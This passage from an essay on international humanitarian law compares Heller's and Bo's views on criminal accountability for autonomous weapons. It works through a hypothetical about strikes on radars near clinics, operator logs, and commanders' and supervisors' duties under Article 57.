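Bo doubts that Heller's comparison is possible. Good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and a machine's accuracy on test data may not carry over to a new battlefield. Armies also mostly use people and machines together, so many errors can't be attributed to just one of them. An operator who approves the software's wrong label has made an error, but so have the people who trained the software and designed the screen.

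Heller and Bo are partly answering different questions. Heller has a good reply to anyone who would ban autonomous weapons solely because some deaths would go unpunished. But one gap in responsibility doesn't justify leaving both open, and Bo is right that states can narrow them.

The clinic example also shows a weakness in comparing error rates. Suppose an enemy parks ten radars beside clinics that opened too recently for planners to know about them. Version B attacks all ten radars and hits patients each time, and no court can convict anyone. In version A, operators notice eight of the clinics. They hold fire seven times, strike once knowing that patients will die, and miss the other two clinics through honest mistakes. Three strikes therefore kill patients, and a court could convict someone for only one of them. The figures are invented, and Heller could reply that operators might also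 attack objects that aren't radars, which the munition would have left alone. But version B made no identification errors in this example, so a comparison limited to how well people and machines recognise targets would not count any of the deaths.

Bo expects courts to convict more people for failing to supervise a system and fewer for actively carrying out an attack. Bo also expects courts to look less for direct intent and more for awareness of a foreseeable risk. This would make it easier to prosecute a commander who launched version B over clinics while knowing its limits.

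A wider crime of recklessness could also make things worse for operators of version A. Someone who keeps approving strikes while knowing that 30 seconds is too short to check a street is also aware of a risk. Bo warns against misplaced blame and gives the example of aviation, where pilots continued to take the blame for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying. The wider crime would be fair only if courts also considered who created the risk and whether the operator could realistically have refused.

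### What an operator's click can prove

Real-time input mainly helps with evidence, because a record of the operator's screen can show what they were able to see. If a red cross was clearly visible on a clinic's roof for two minutes, the operator will struggle to claim they did not know about it. A record may also clear an operator whose screen showed an empty street.

Autonomous weapons can also keep logs. Heller thinks anyone who deliberately uses one to commit a war crime will almost certainly leave a trace in its orders or programming. Bo and colleagues agree that digital logs could help investigators, but warn that opaque AI could make it harder to establish what happened. For version B, a log could show which signal matched the profile and when the munition dived, but not that anyone knew about the clinic at that moment, because nobody was looking.

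Having a person choose the target can also make it possible to prosecute the commander. If the operator in version A knowingly kills the patients, a subordinate has committed a crime, and the commander may be responsible for failing to prevent or punish it. Real-time input also lets somebody cancel the attack shortly before impact. If that person sees the clinic and does nothing, the state has probably broken Article 57, even if the original order was lawful.

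But the click proves only that the operator meant to hit the radar. It isn't evidence that they knew about the patients, and prosecutors usually have to establish knowledge. An operator who approves every proposal without looking is very hard to convict, because they learn almost nothing about what they are attacking. Bo similarly argues that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises meaningful judgement.

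With a veto design, prosecutors would have to show that the supervisor had a legal duty to stop the strike, knew enough to do so and could have acted in time. Bo expects such cases to become more common as people increasingly supervise weapons instead of choosing targets.

Bo and colleagues recommend that states specify who should do what, when and where in the use of an autonomous weapon, and what knowledge and care each person needs. A rule on real-time input could do this by requiring the operator to search a set distance around the target and mark any civilian buildings before approving the strike. An operator who approved the strike without searching would then have broken a specific duty. The armed forces could discipline the operator, and the other side could more easily show that the state had failed to take a feasible precaution, even if no court could convict anyone of a war crime.
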